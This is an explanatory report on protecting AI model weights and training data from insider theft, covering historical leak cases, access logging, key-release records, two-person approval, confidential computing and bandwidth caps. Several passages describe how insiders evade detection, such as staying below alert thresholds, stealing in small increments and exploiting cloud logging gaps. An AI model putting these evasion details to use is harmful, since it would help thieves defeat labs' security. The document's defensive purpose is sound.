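Researchers have looked for patterns across many such cases. Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division maintains the largest collection, which Gardner and colleagues drew on. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, examined 48 of its cases in detail and described two typical kinds of thief. The "entitled independent" acts mainly alone and takes work to a new job or a side business, often believing they have a right to what they helped create. The "ambitious leader" recruits others and plans the theft for a larger purpose, such as founding a competitor or supplying a foreign organisation.

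In CERT's *Insider Threat Control*, Hanley and Montelibano (2011) reported that many of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They turned this into a rule for log-search software. When someone gives notice, the software searches the previous 30 days for large emails to outside addresses and keeps searching until the person has gone. A lab would also need to cover cloud uploads and external drives.

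The allegations against Xuechen Li and the unnamed OpenAI employee fit the pattern closely. Linwei Ding's case fits only in part. A 30-day review might have caught his last downloads, but by the time he resigned he had been uploading documents for more than nineteen months. Someone who is working for a government, or who wants to keep stealing, has good reason not to resign.

### The critical path

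Shaw and Sellers (2015) proposed a model of how an employee comes to do harm, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. It has four parts:

- **Predispositions**, which a person brings to the job, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty getting on with others, or risky personal contacts.
- **Stressors**, such as debt, divorce, demotion or a lost promotion.
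- **Concerning behaviour** that other people can observe, such as security violations, angry disputes or unexplained travel.
- **A poor organisational response**, in which managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or react so harshly that they make matters worse.

Risk grows as these accumulate. Most people who have a predisposition and then suffer a setback harm nobody, so the model cannot be used to identify thieves. The fourth part is the most useful because an employer can do little about a divorce but can choose how to respond when a colleague reports a problem. Teixeira's unit repeatedly told him to stop but did not restrict his access. Dismissing someone abruptly while leaving their accounts open would be the opposite mistake.

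The model fits aggrieved employees better than employees who were paid by outsiders. Abouammo's alleged motive was money, and no part of the public account of his case depends on a workplace grievance. The model is also easier to fit to a person in hindsight. Almost everyone has had a setback and an argument with a manager, and an investigator who already knows the outcome will find them. The House committee's account of Snowden follows the model's sequence almost exactly, which may be because the model is right or because the committee was looking for that kind of story.

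### Lessons from nuclear and other high-security sites

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collects serious failures at heavily protected organisations and examines the wrong assumptions made by the people in charge. Four of its warnings apply directly to an AI lab.

Insider cases in other fields suggest that background checks alone won't solve the problem. In December 2004, a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast of about £26 million. Two employees had to cooperate to open the vault, so the gang held the families of two employees hostage. Both men could have passed any character check. The robbery also shows how a two-person rule can fail, because the rule only raises the number of people an attacker must control from one to two.

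Managers also cannot assume that someone will read warning signs correctly. Before the Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, and the FBI had intercepted his emails to an extremist preacher. But his official evaluations praised him, so FBI investigators who checked his file saw the record of a good officer and closed their inquiry. Security staff in Massachusetts were in a similar position when they received the softened account of Teixeira.

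Insiders learn how the security works. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own case database for his name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The searches could have exposed him, but the FBI rarely audited them. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab who can read the alert rules or query the access log can stay below each threshold and will know at once if an investigation has begun.

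Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on any single measure, and a Russian theft shows why. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. The plant wrote off around 3 percent of its material as normal waste, so he took a little at a time and the accounts never showed a loss. Police caught him by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for stealing batteries. An insider could use the same method at an AI lab that looks only for large transfers.

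These cases show that each failure can happen at an organisation that takes security seriously. Bunn and Sagan chose them because they were disastrous, so they can't be used to estimate how often each failure happens.

### How far the findings transfer to AI labs

All of this evidence comes from people who were caught. Manning and Snowden wanted the public to see what they had taken, and Teixeira's posts spread beyond his chat group. All three were exposed because the material was published or because they talked about it. A thief who sells a model's weights to one buyer has no reason to publish anything. If the NSA did not notice Snowden until he went missing, it could well have missed a similar contractor who copied as much, told nobody and kept coming to work.

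The research also mostly lacks a comparison group of innocent staff. Suppose a lab employs 2,000 people, five of whom are thieves, and four of the five have a grievance against their manager. A study of the five would report that 80 percent of thieves were aggrieved. But if one in five honest employees is aggrieved too, then about 400 people at the lab have a grievance, and roughly 99 percent of them have stolen nothing. Case files can supply the first percentage and never the second. (The numbers are invented, but any rare crime gives a similar result.)

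The inquiries contain hints of what a comparison group would have shown. Other analysts in Manning's unit copied files to discs, administrators in Hawaii routinely moved data in bulk, and many of Teixeira's colleagues thought they could read anything on the network. In each case, the behaviour that looks damning in the inquiry was close to normal in that workplace. In a lab where researchers habitually copy checkpoints to convenient places, a leaker's copying would also look close to normal, so tightening ordinary practice may help more than searching for unusual people.

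This problem weakens claims about who becomes a thief far more than findings about which controls were missing. Showing that the night crew could print without supervision doesn't require a control group. It is less certain that a missing control would have stopped the person, because a determined insider adapts, as Snowden did when he drove back to his old desk. The finding about resignation also remains reasonably useful, since a lab can act on it without suspecting anyone in particular. If 15 percent of the 2,000 employees leave each year, about 25 people leave each month, few enough for a person to review each one's recent transfers.

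Some of these lessons are less useful for weights than for documents. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira collected material over months, which gave colleagues time to notice. Someone could copy a model's weights out in minutes or hours, so a colleague would have to report them before the theft, when there may be little to see. Restricted evaluations are much closer to classified documents, because they may interest people who have no need to see them and can be copied by hand, as Teixeira did. Colleagues who notice odd questions or unexplained reading are therefore likely to help more in protecting dangerous test transcripts than in protecting a checkpoint.

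Labs also have less power over their staff than the agencies had. The government could investigate Snowden's past and give him polygraph tests. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second. It found negative information about Teixeira, but cleared him anyway and did not tell his unit what it had found. A company that tried to gather as much about its employees would run into employment and privacy law, and might create some of the resentment it was trying to detect. Labs can more easily copy the simple measures that the agencies neglected: limiting who can write to removable media, telling staff that a login is not permission to browse, and giving colleagues somewhere to report a concern without fear of ruining someone's career.

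## What should an access log record about weights and training data?

A developer has to record what happens to every copy of a model's weights, from the first checkpoint until someone deletes the last copy. Outside the main storage, the model usually also exists in backups, on the servers that handle customer requests, in smaller compressed versions and at a cloud provider. A thief could take any of these copies, and a log that covers only the main storage would miss the theft.

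### From first checkpoint to deletion

No single system can log all of this, so the table lists what to record at each step and which system can record it. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and a model registry is a company's catalogue of its models.

| Step | What to record | System that can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training writes a checkpoint | Job, person who started it, code and data versions, size | Job scheduler, storage service |
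| Storage | Location, owner, changes of permission, backups | Storage service, backup system |
| Decryption | Key, requester, requesting machine, file | Key service |
| Loading for inference | Model version, servers that loaded it, bytes read | Serving system, storage service |
| Fine-tuning | Parent checkpoint, added data, new checkpoint | Job scheduler, model registry |
| Compression | Parent checkpoint, method, size and location of the new copy | Job scheduler, model registry |
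| Copying to a cloud partner | Approval, destination account, bytes sent and received | Network gateway, both companies' storage |
| Deletion | Copies deleted, person responsible, keys destroyed | Storage service, backup system, key service |

Compression often stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four shrinks a 1.1-terabyte checkpoint to about 275 gigabytes. The smaller copy may work nearly as well and takes a quarter of the time to steal. If the registry lists it as a new and unrelated file, alerts that staff set for the original will not cover it, so each copy's record should identify the checkpoint it was made from.

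Once a server has loaded a model, the decrypted weights are in its memory, and the storage service cannot record what happens to that copy. If an administrator copied the weights from memory, only the server's own logs or the network's would show it. RAND points out that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full file. A company can therefore let engineers start a program that loads the model without letting them open the file, which makes any direct read by a person easy to spot in the log.

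After weights or training data are transferred to a cloud partner, the developer depends on the partner's records. Google Cloud offers customers a separate log, called Access Transparency, that records what Google staff do when they access customer content. Deletion is the hardest step to verify, because a log can show which copies someone deleted but not that no others exist. Destroying the decryption key helps because it makes every remaining encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups.

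### What cloud providers record by default

A company that rents cloud storage and keeps the default settings may have no record of anyone reading its weights. According to *Logging data events*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, its logging service does not record the reading, writing or deleting of stored files unless the customer selects these "data events", which are charged as an extra. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot turn off the log of administrative changes, but they have to turn on the log of data access themselves for every product except the BigQuery database. With these defaults, an investigator could find out who gave an engineer permission to read a checkpoint but not whether the engineer read it.

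cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail*, a practitioner's blog post, describes this problem after a leak of AWS credentials. The logs showed that nobody had used the credentials to change the company's systems, but they could not show whether anyone had downloaded its files.

Two less obvious gaps could affect weights. At AWS, reading a disk snapshot, a frozen copy of an entire disk, is also a data event, so a company that logs only the storage folder holding the weights could miss someone taking them from a snapshot. Google Cloud writes no access logs for files that are open to all users. If an engineer made a folder public by mistake, the weights would be exposed and Google Cloud would stop recording who read them, although the administrative log would still show the permission change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both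 misconfigured access and insider access as routes to model theft.

AWS's *Log data events for S3 buckets with sensitive data* explains how to log reads and writes for chosen buckets, AWS's term for storage folders. This logging is inexpensive enough to use for weights. If servers read a 1.1-terabyte checkpoint in 64-megabyte pieces, each load generates about 17,000 events. At the price cloudonaut quotes, $0.10 per 100,000 events, logging a thousand loads a day would cost around $17 a day.

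### Why the release of a key is worth recording

Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, published by an association of AI developers, recommends encrypting weights in storage, in backups and in transit. Encryption also gives a developer a convenient place to record access. In a typical arrangement:

1. The storage system obtains a new key from a separate key service and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
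2. It stores a locked copy of that key beside the checkpoint. Only the key service can unlock it.
3. A program that wants to read the checkpoint sends the locked copy to the key service, which checks the program's permission, returns a usable key and logs the request.

Anyone with an encrypted copy has to get through the third step, whether the copy came from main storage, a backup or a discarded disk. The log of that step is also much shorter, with one entry where the storage service might write 17,000. AWS logs all operations of its key service, including requests to decrypt. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* includes the user, time and network address but omits the encrypted and decrypted content, so nobody can steal a key by reading the log.

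A cost-saving option can make this record less detailed. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that customers can let the storage service use one temporary key for a whole bucket. The key service then receives fewer requests, and its log identifies the bucket instead of the file. AWS later extended the option so that separate sessions can share a key if they come from the same role (a set of permissions that several users can take on) and have matching policies. The log might then contain only one entry for two engineers who read different checkpoints. A lab can avoid this by turning the option off for weights.

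Even a complete record of key releases does not show how much of the file the program read or where the data went. A program that keeps the key can also decrypt the file again without requesting another release. The storage and network logs have to supply this information.

The key service can also check which program is requesting a key. Some machines can produce an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the program running on it. AWS publishes a policy that releases a key only to an enclave, an isolated part of a machine, whose measurements match approved values. Under that policy, someone who stole an engineer's password could not obtain the key from an ordinary laptop. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* shows that the log can include attestation details, so investigators can see which program received the key as well as which account requested it.

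### Separating people from machines

Programs read weights far more often than people do. A server loads them every time it starts, and a training job may return to its own checkpoints for weeks. If engineers can use the same accounts as these programs, a rare human read is hard to find among thousands of routine ones. Separate accounts solve most of this problem because security staff can then review each human read individually and check program reads by comparing totals. For example, if the scheduler started 40 servers but the key service released 41 keys, staff need to explain the extra release.

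A program's account still has to lead back to somebody. Suppose twelve engineers know the password of an account that compresses models. Its log entries will be accurate and nearly useless, because any of the twelve could have made them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid such static credentials. A traceable arrangement works like this:

1. An engineer logs in under their own name and submits a job.
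2. The scheduler records the engineer, the device and the version of the code, and gives the job a number.
3. The scheduler issues a credential that works only for that job and expires when it ends.
4. The storage and key services write the job number into every entry the job causes.

For scheduled jobs, the log should show a named owner and the last person to change the code. Otherwise an engineer could edit a nightly job to copy weights or training data under someone else's name.

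Cloud logs can fail to show which person accessed a file. When one Google Cloud service calls another, the log shows the caller's address only as "private", even if a person started the action. Some virtual machines do pass on an address, but it is the immediate caller's unless the customer has configured explicit delegation. Official minimum standards do not necessarily require logs to identify a person either. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US agencies to keep logs that let them determine the identity that performed an operation, but an account shared by twelve people arguably satisfies that wording.

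### Training data

Tampering is the greater danger for training data, so its log should focus on writes. It should also record reads of private, licensed or carefully selected material.

A log can expose unauthorised edits only if the company knows what an authorised edit looks like. The simplest method is to forbid changes to existing files and save every edit as a new numbered version. For each version, the log should record the person or job that made it, the approval, the source of the new material, and the number of examples added, changed and removed. A version that didn't come from an approved job is suspicious even if its contents look normal.

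The same rules should apply to the programs that filter and select the data. An insider who edits a filter can remove a whole category of examples without touching any stored file. The log should also cover labels and ratings from human reviewers, because they shape the model too.

Logging every read is harder for training data than for weights. Logging a training job that reads a billion small files in a day would cost about $1,000 at cloudonaut's price, and nearly all the entries would be routine. AWS lets customers log writes without reads and filter events by identity. A lab could log every write, log every read by a person, and record each training job's reads as one entry with the job number, the data version and the total bytes.

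### Tying a model to its data and code

When a lab finds that someone has tampered with a dataset, it needs to know which models trained on it. Logging a cryptographic hash of each file is more reliable than logging its name, because people rename and overwrite files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file produces an entirely different string. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

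Before training starts, the scheduler can list the fingerprints of every data file, the code, the settings and any parent checkpoint, then fingerprint the whole list. When training ends, it records the list's fingerprint beside that of the new weights. If staff later learn that version 14 of a dataset contains planted examples, they can search for that version's fingerprint to find every model trained on it and any models fine-tuned from those.

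A model's history should also include decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a record that links each dataset version, training run and checkpoint to the approvals and waivers behind it. They argue that existing tools for tracking experiments capture data and code versions well but often omit who approved a change and why. In their detailed scenarios, which involve a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, investigators cannot easily tell which version was running when something went wrong because the evidence is scattered across configuration files, trackers and emails.

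A matching fingerprint shows that a file is the same as the one on the list, but not that the data was clean when someone made the list or that the training job used it. Retraining the model is a poor check because large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice. Fingerprints are also poor at catching stolen copies in transit, since compressing, splitting or re-encrypting the weights changes the fingerprint completely. Converting notes into PDFs allegedly helped Linwei Ding avoid detection at Google in a similar way.

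### A full record, read beside two others

The invented record below describes a compression job at a lab in San Francisco. It goes well beyond NIST's minimum fields because it traces the request from the person to the file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Decrypt and read checkpoint; write compressed copy |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 17:05:42 to 17:21:07 UTC |
| Machine identity | Compression service, job 7714 |
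| Person | Engineer 2291, logged in with a hardware key the previous evening |
| Device | Workstation 214, fourth floor, local keyboard |
| Machine that ran the job | Compute node 88, attestation matches approved software |
| Asset | Checkpoint 112, unreleased model, fingerprint 9f3c… |
| Permission | Temporary read access, expires 19:00 UTC |
| Stated reason | "4-bit copy for internal speed test" |
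| Approver | Team lead 1040, 16 November, 22:10 UTC |
| Key release | Key service entry 660182 |
| Bytes read | 1.1 terabytes, the whole checkpoint |
| Bytes written | 275 gigabytes to internal test storage, fingerprint 41be… |
| Outcome | Success |

Everything here looks proper. The engineer had a reason and an approval, and the job wrote its output to the right place.

The network log shows that node 88 sent 281 gigabytes to a cloud partner between 17:40 and 18:19 UTC. This is also unremarkable, because the lab trains models at this partner and sends data there all day. The traffic is encrypted, so the network log records its size and destination but not its content. The badge log shows that engineer 2291 entered the building at 09:20 local time, an ordinary hour.

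San Francisco is eight hours behind UTC in November, so the engineer scanned in at 17:20 UTC. Someone had started the job from the engineer's keyboard fifteen minutes earlier, in a session left open overnight. About twenty minutes after the job finished, the same node sent out slightly more data than the compressed copy contained, although the approval covered only an internal test. The three logs suggest that somebody used an unlocked computer to make a small copy of the model and send it away. The events could also be innocent, if the engineer followed a colleague through the door at nine, went out for coffee and scanned the badge only on returning, and the transfer was another team's data. Badge records can also be false, as they were in Ding's case. Even so, an investigator now has a specific question to ask the engineer and a destination account to freeze.

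All of this depends on the records sharing identifiers. The lab has to know which badge belongs to engineer 2291 and which network address node 88 was using at that minute, since addresses can move between machines.

### Clocks, volume and retention

The fifteen-minute gap would vanish if the badge reader's clock were off by twenty minutes in the wrong direction. It would also vanish if an analyst read 09:20 as UTC, because the engineer would then seem to have arrived almost eight hours before the job began. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a NIST draft (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), tells organisations to decide how to synchronise clocks, which time format to use and whether to record time zones. OMB requires agencies to synchronise their systems to a traceable time source. A lab should do the same for its door readers and cameras, which a different department often manages.

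Logging too much can cause problems. Scarfone and Souppaya give the example of an old system that staff configure to record every possible event, which slows the machine and overwrites earlier entries too soon. They also recommend checking that logging is still on and working, because a source that has stopped logging can look like one with little activity.

Heavy summarising causes the opposite problem. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes the logging design that CISA published in August 2026. CISA warns that a connected log source can be useless if its data arrives late, lacks key details or survives only as summaries. A daily total for each account, for example, would have hidden the useful details of job 7714. CISA also advises agencies not to let their analysis software hold the only lasting copy of an event.

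US rules on how long agencies must keep logs have loosened. Until May 2026, as AWS told its government customers, agencies had to keep the required logs for 30 months, with the first 12 months instantly searchable. OMB withdrew that rule because keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new rule requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. But OMB's scoring table requires only three months of searchable logs at the level agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's guidance.

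A year is too short a time to keep access logs for weights. Ding's uploads began more than nineteen months before Google searched his history, so a company that deleted its logs after twelve months would have lost roughly the first seven months of evidence. The most important records also take up little storage. If a lab's key service releases 100,000 keys a day and each entry takes two kilobytes, ten years of entries come to about 730 gigabytes, less than the single checkpoint in the example. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* gives 3,650 days as the longest retention period a customer can set, so a lab can keep records of key releases, human reads and permission changes for a decade.

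Bulky records can be deleted much sooner. The earlier federal rules required agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours, and Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reported that agencies were unlikely to detect a breach in that time. A lab would learn more from a year of entries that record only the sender, destination, time and size of each transfer. Those four details were enough to expose the suspicious upload from node 88.

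Coverage matters as much as duration. OMB's highest score requires logs from 95 percent of a system's equipment. That may be a demanding target for a government department, but if a lab leaves 5 percent of its weight servers unlogged, a thief could use those servers without appearing in the logs.

### Sensitive content in the log

Logs can leak secrets. Scarfone and Souppaya warn that they may capture passwords, private keys, access tokens and personal information, sometimes by accident. For instance, a password typed into a command may stay in the command log for years. Software can remove text that matches known patterns before it stores an entry, but it will miss some secrets. Entries about training data should identify examples by fingerprint and count, because copying the text into the log would create a second, less protected dataset.

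Even a clean log can help a thief, because entries like the sample record give the location of an unreleased model, the software that can decrypt it and the name of the person who approves requests. Google Cloud requires a separate permission to read data-access logs, so a customer can give engineers the administrative logs they need for repairs while letting only a few investigators see who read which files. The lab should also log the investigators' searches, since one of them might be checking for records of their own activity.

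## Which access limits make theft slow and visible?

Even a complete access log is weak evidence if thousands of people have standing access, meaning permission that doesn't expire. Suppose 3,000 employees can open a company's model weights whenever they like, and each does so twice a month. The log gains 6,000 authorised entries a month, and a theft adds one more. An investigator can't find the theft by searching for unauthorised access, because the thief had permission to open the weights. If only 30 people have access, the log gains 60 entries a month, and a reviewer can ask about every one. Wide access also gives an intruder 3,000 accounts to attack instead of 30.

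An access limit can block a theft outright. It can also make a theft easier to notice by forcing the thief to ask for permission, involve a colleague or spend days on a transfer.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company has to know where its weights are before it can restrict access to them. Starting at SL2, RAND has developers move every copy onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and many other controls depend on this step. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said in the talk *Security* that as late as May 2025, researchers at AI developers sometimes kept weights on their own laptops. Central storage mainly helps against careless insiders, who leave copies behind and forget them.

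Central storage also makes it practical to give each account only the permissions its work requires, a rule called least privilege. At SL3, RAND calls it critical to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights, but its experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A cut leaves fewer employees with the opportunity to steal the weights and fewer accounts useful to an intruder. It does not stop a malicious employee who keeps access, and it may show a foreign recruiter whom to approach.

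The number of people with access also tends to creep back up, because people keep their old permissions when they change teams. For *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to hospital records, Hystad (2014) asked the system's administrators about their main problems. They could not quickly see what a given user could open, and departments did not follow the rules for ending access. The access system also had no link to the personnel system. A lab that connects the two systems can withdraw permissions automatically on the day someone moves or resigns.

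### Permission that expires

Under time-limited permission, nobody can open the weights by default. An engineer requests access to a particular checkpoint for a stated purpose, and the system grants it for perhaps two hours. Someone who needs two such windows a month has access for 4 of the month's 730 or so hours. An intruder who steals that engineer's password probably can't open the weights immediately. The intruder can wait for the next window or submit a request in the engineer's name, but the engineer may notice a request they didn't make.

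Expiring access is much weaker against an engineer who is planning a theft, because the engineer can request access when ready, and two hours is enough to copy a model over a fast network. The request does give the company a dated statement of purpose to compare with what the engineer did. If an engineer asks for access to debug one function and then reads an entire checkpoint, the company can question that more easily than the same read under a permission granted three years ago.

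Staff dislike short access windows. At the hospital trust that Hystad studied, a user who opened a record outside the normal rules had access for one day by default. Clinical staff ranked the one-day default among their ten main difficulties, although they could choose a longer period themselves.

### A second person's approval

Multi-party authorisation is a rule that a second person must approve an action before it can happen. RAND includes it at SL3. Software has to enforce the rule, or a hurried engineer will simply skip it. A sound design might work like this:

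1. An engineer submits the exact action, including the checkpoint, the program and its version, and the destination of any output.
2. The system sends the request to an approver the engineer did not choose.
3. The approver signs that request with their own hardware key.
4. The key service checks both signatures, and releases the decryption key only if the action still matches the request.

Without the final check, an engineer could win approval for a harmless program and then run a different one. The rule also has to cover changes to the list of approvers, because otherwise an administrator could add a second account to the list and use it to approve their own requests. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, similarly recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those for insiders, against "unilateral modification" as well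 as theft.

A second approver can stop a lone thief whose request looks odd, or an intruder who controls one account. The approver may also spot a mistake, such as an unprotected destination.

Two insiders can defeat a two-person rule by working together, and the risk depends heavily on how many people are authorised. Suppose one employee in 200 would help to steal weights, and these employees are spread randomly across the company. Among 40 authorised people, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one is willing, but only about a 2 percent chance that at least two are, so the rule cuts the risk roughly tenfold. Among 2,000 authorised people, about ten would be willing, and the company would be relying on them not to find one another.

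Conspirators seek out help rather than rely on chance. The "ambitious leader" in Carnegie Mellon's cases recruits colleagues, and the gang that robbed the Northern Bank coerced both of the employees it needed. Staff also lend each other credentials, so one person may control two accounts. For example, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was abroad.

Choosing the approver at random from another team makes collusion harder. If a thief has one accomplice among 39 possible approvers, the system will pick the accomplice about once in 39 requests. The other 38 go to honest people, who may notice something wrong if they read the requests.

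### How approval turns into habit

If approvers sign every request they receive, a thief can get approval without an accomplice. Someone who has approved forty legitimate requests a day for a year has learned that reading them closely is wasted effort. The best measurements of this kind of decline in scrutiny come from Norwegian hospitals, although staff there approved their own access.

Hospitals, unlike most security-critical systems, allow access when in doubt, because a doctor who cannot open a record may harm the patient. They therefore need an emergency override, which grants access without normal permission on condition that the hospital records and reviews it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) describes this "break-the-glass" access and notes that its breadth makes misuse hard to detect.

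*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed one month of access logs from eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff could override the record system's ordinary access rules. One kind of override was for emergencies. The other was for unforeseen but legitimate needs that the rules did not cover, and staff chose a reason from a list. Hystad gives the design and the rates, citing Røstad's later doctoral thesis.

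Staff used the emergency override 67 times in the month and the general override for 17 percent of all record openings. (Hystad also gives a figure of 54,096 for the general override, but it does not fit the other figures and may be a count of patients.) Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to be exceptions. They also found it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and staff had given predefined or uninformative reasons. Røstad and Edsberg were measuring how routine the overrides had become, so the 17 percent is not a rate of abuse.

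Hystad summarises other Norwegian evidence that supports this. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15 percent of opened documents, and a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found the step irritating and the rest said that one gets used to it. In October 2012, Sørlandet hospital trust switched to a system meant to tie access to treatment decisions. Staff still used overrides 33,577 times in two months of 2013, and only 180 of those were emergencies. Some misuse also occurred, since 17.6 percent of 395 Norwegian health workers in a separate survey admitted having read a record at least once without a professional reason.

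An AI lab can be stricter, since keeping a checkpoint closed for an hour is unlikely to kill anyone. It can reserve overrides for serious outages and alert someone outside the team each time. One reviewer can handle sixty-seven uses a month, which is about two a day. If staff use an override often, it is usually better to work out what they need and provide it without an exception, as Røstad and Edsberg concluded from the informative reasons in the log. If engineers override the controls every week to restart a server, the lab should give them permission to restart servers and nothing more.

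A lab can also check whether its approvers still read the requests by measuring how long they spend on each one and occasionally sending one they should refuse. An approver who accepts a thousand requests in a row, at four seconds each, provides very little protection.

### Use without copying

Approvals stay rare if people can do most of their work without opening the weights. A narrow interface is a program that carries out a few permitted operations on a model and returns only the results. For example, a researcher testing how well a model answers chemistry questions can submit questions and receive answers through it, but cannot request the weights file.

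At SL3, RAND recommends that authorised users reach the weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying, offers simple forms of access and contains as little outside code as possible. At SL4, it recommends that all external interfaces also run on specialised hardware. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the dispute over how many people to authorise, since hundreds of researchers could then use a model that only a few people could copy.

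Someone studying how a model works internally may want to do more than ask it questions, such as read its intermediate calculations or change individual weights. An interface that runs any code this person submits gives almost as much access as the weight file itself. Nevo suggests matching the protection to the flexibility of the access, with vetted interfaces for ordinary use and an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection) for the most flexible access to highly sensitive material. At SL5, RAND would keep all weights on an isolated network except those in production use. Its transfer rules would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

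A malicious researcher, a blackmailed one or an intruder using a researcher's account cannot get the weights file through a narrow interface, but the interface does not stop the engineers who maintain it. Users can also extract some of a model's value by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation. RAND's SL3 measures therefore include a cap on queries from the same credentials.

### Confidential computing

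Interfaces hide the weights from users, but an administrator who controls a server's operating system can normally read the memory of any program on it, including a model's decrypted weights. Confidential computing uses the hardware to prevent this. The key service releases the decryption key only if the machine's attestation shows that it is running an approved program. That program then decrypts the weights in a protected area of memory that the operating system and its administrators cannot read.

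The technique is aimed at people in a position like Edward Snowden's, who maintain systems without needing to read what is on them. It also covers a cloud provider's technicians and intruders who have taken over the server. It does not protect against someone who can change the approved program. If an engineer adds a line that writes the weights to an output file, and the company approves the new version, the hardware will protect a program that leaks the weights. Review by a second person is therefore more important for changes to that program than for almost anything else.

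RAND requires confidential computing at SL4, "when available". Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for securing weights, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it nascent and not ready for production. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security.

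A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Companies already use hardware security modules, which hold a secret key and perform operations with it but never release it. A similar device for AI would hold a whole model and release only its answers. RAND recommends developing one so that companies could run production models at SL5.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. It can work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. The time needed to steal the weights is their size in bits (16 trillion for two terabytes) divided by the transfer speed in bits per second.

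| Maximum outgoing speed | 2 terabytes of weights | Copy compressed to 500 gigabytes | 10 kilobytes of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.08 seconds |

These figures assume that the thief uses the whole allowance day and night, that the network adds no overhead, and that all the data passes through the capped connection. Sharing the connection with other traffic would slow the theft. If the cap applied to each machine instead of the whole network, a thief using 100 machines at 1 megabit a second each would finish in under two days. A thief could also carry the weights out on a portable drive, so RAND prohibits devices near the weight storage at SL4 and adds rigorous device inspections at SL5.

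RAND recommends output limits at SL4, enforced in hardware because an administrator could quietly raise a limit set in software. Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody notices it in time. Organisations reportedly take 81 days on average to contain an insider incident. A thief copying two terabytes at 100 megabits a second would finish long before then, while at 1 megabit a second the copying would take over three months longer than that average. But Ding uploaded files for about a year, and in that time a thief could take two terabytes at half a megabit a second. The company should therefore also add up how much data each account has sent, and each destination has received, over many months.

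RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these bandwidth caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and severely disruptive. Both views can be right, depending on which machines are capped. A group of servers generating text for 10,000 users at once, at 100 tokens a second each and four bytes a token, needs only 32 megabits a second. A thief who diverted a tenth of that would need about 58 days to send two terabytes. But a training cluster that sends a two-terabyte checkpoint to another site every hour needs about 4.4 gigabits a second, and a cap high enough to allow that would also let a thief take the model in an hour.

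Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to protect smaller secrets. Thiergart points out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. To make ten kilobytes take 185 days to steal, a company would have to limit its network to one bit every 200 seconds, and an employee could still memorise the idea and leave with it. The group with access is also harder to keep small because, as RAND observes, researchers who improve a model and engineers who make it run efficiently both need to know its architecture, while few of them need to read its weights. Companies therefore have to rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect these secrets.

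### The cost to research

Thiergart argues that compartmentalisation as extreme as that of US government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies, but gives no figure. RAND reports that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and that its experts' estimates of the costs varied widely. The SL5 rules would clearly hinder some work, since staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production.

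Competition makes companies reluctant to pay for security. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in it puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. The essay proposes that the US government help develop security tools in advance, so that companies can adopt them quickly if a model becomes important enough to national security.

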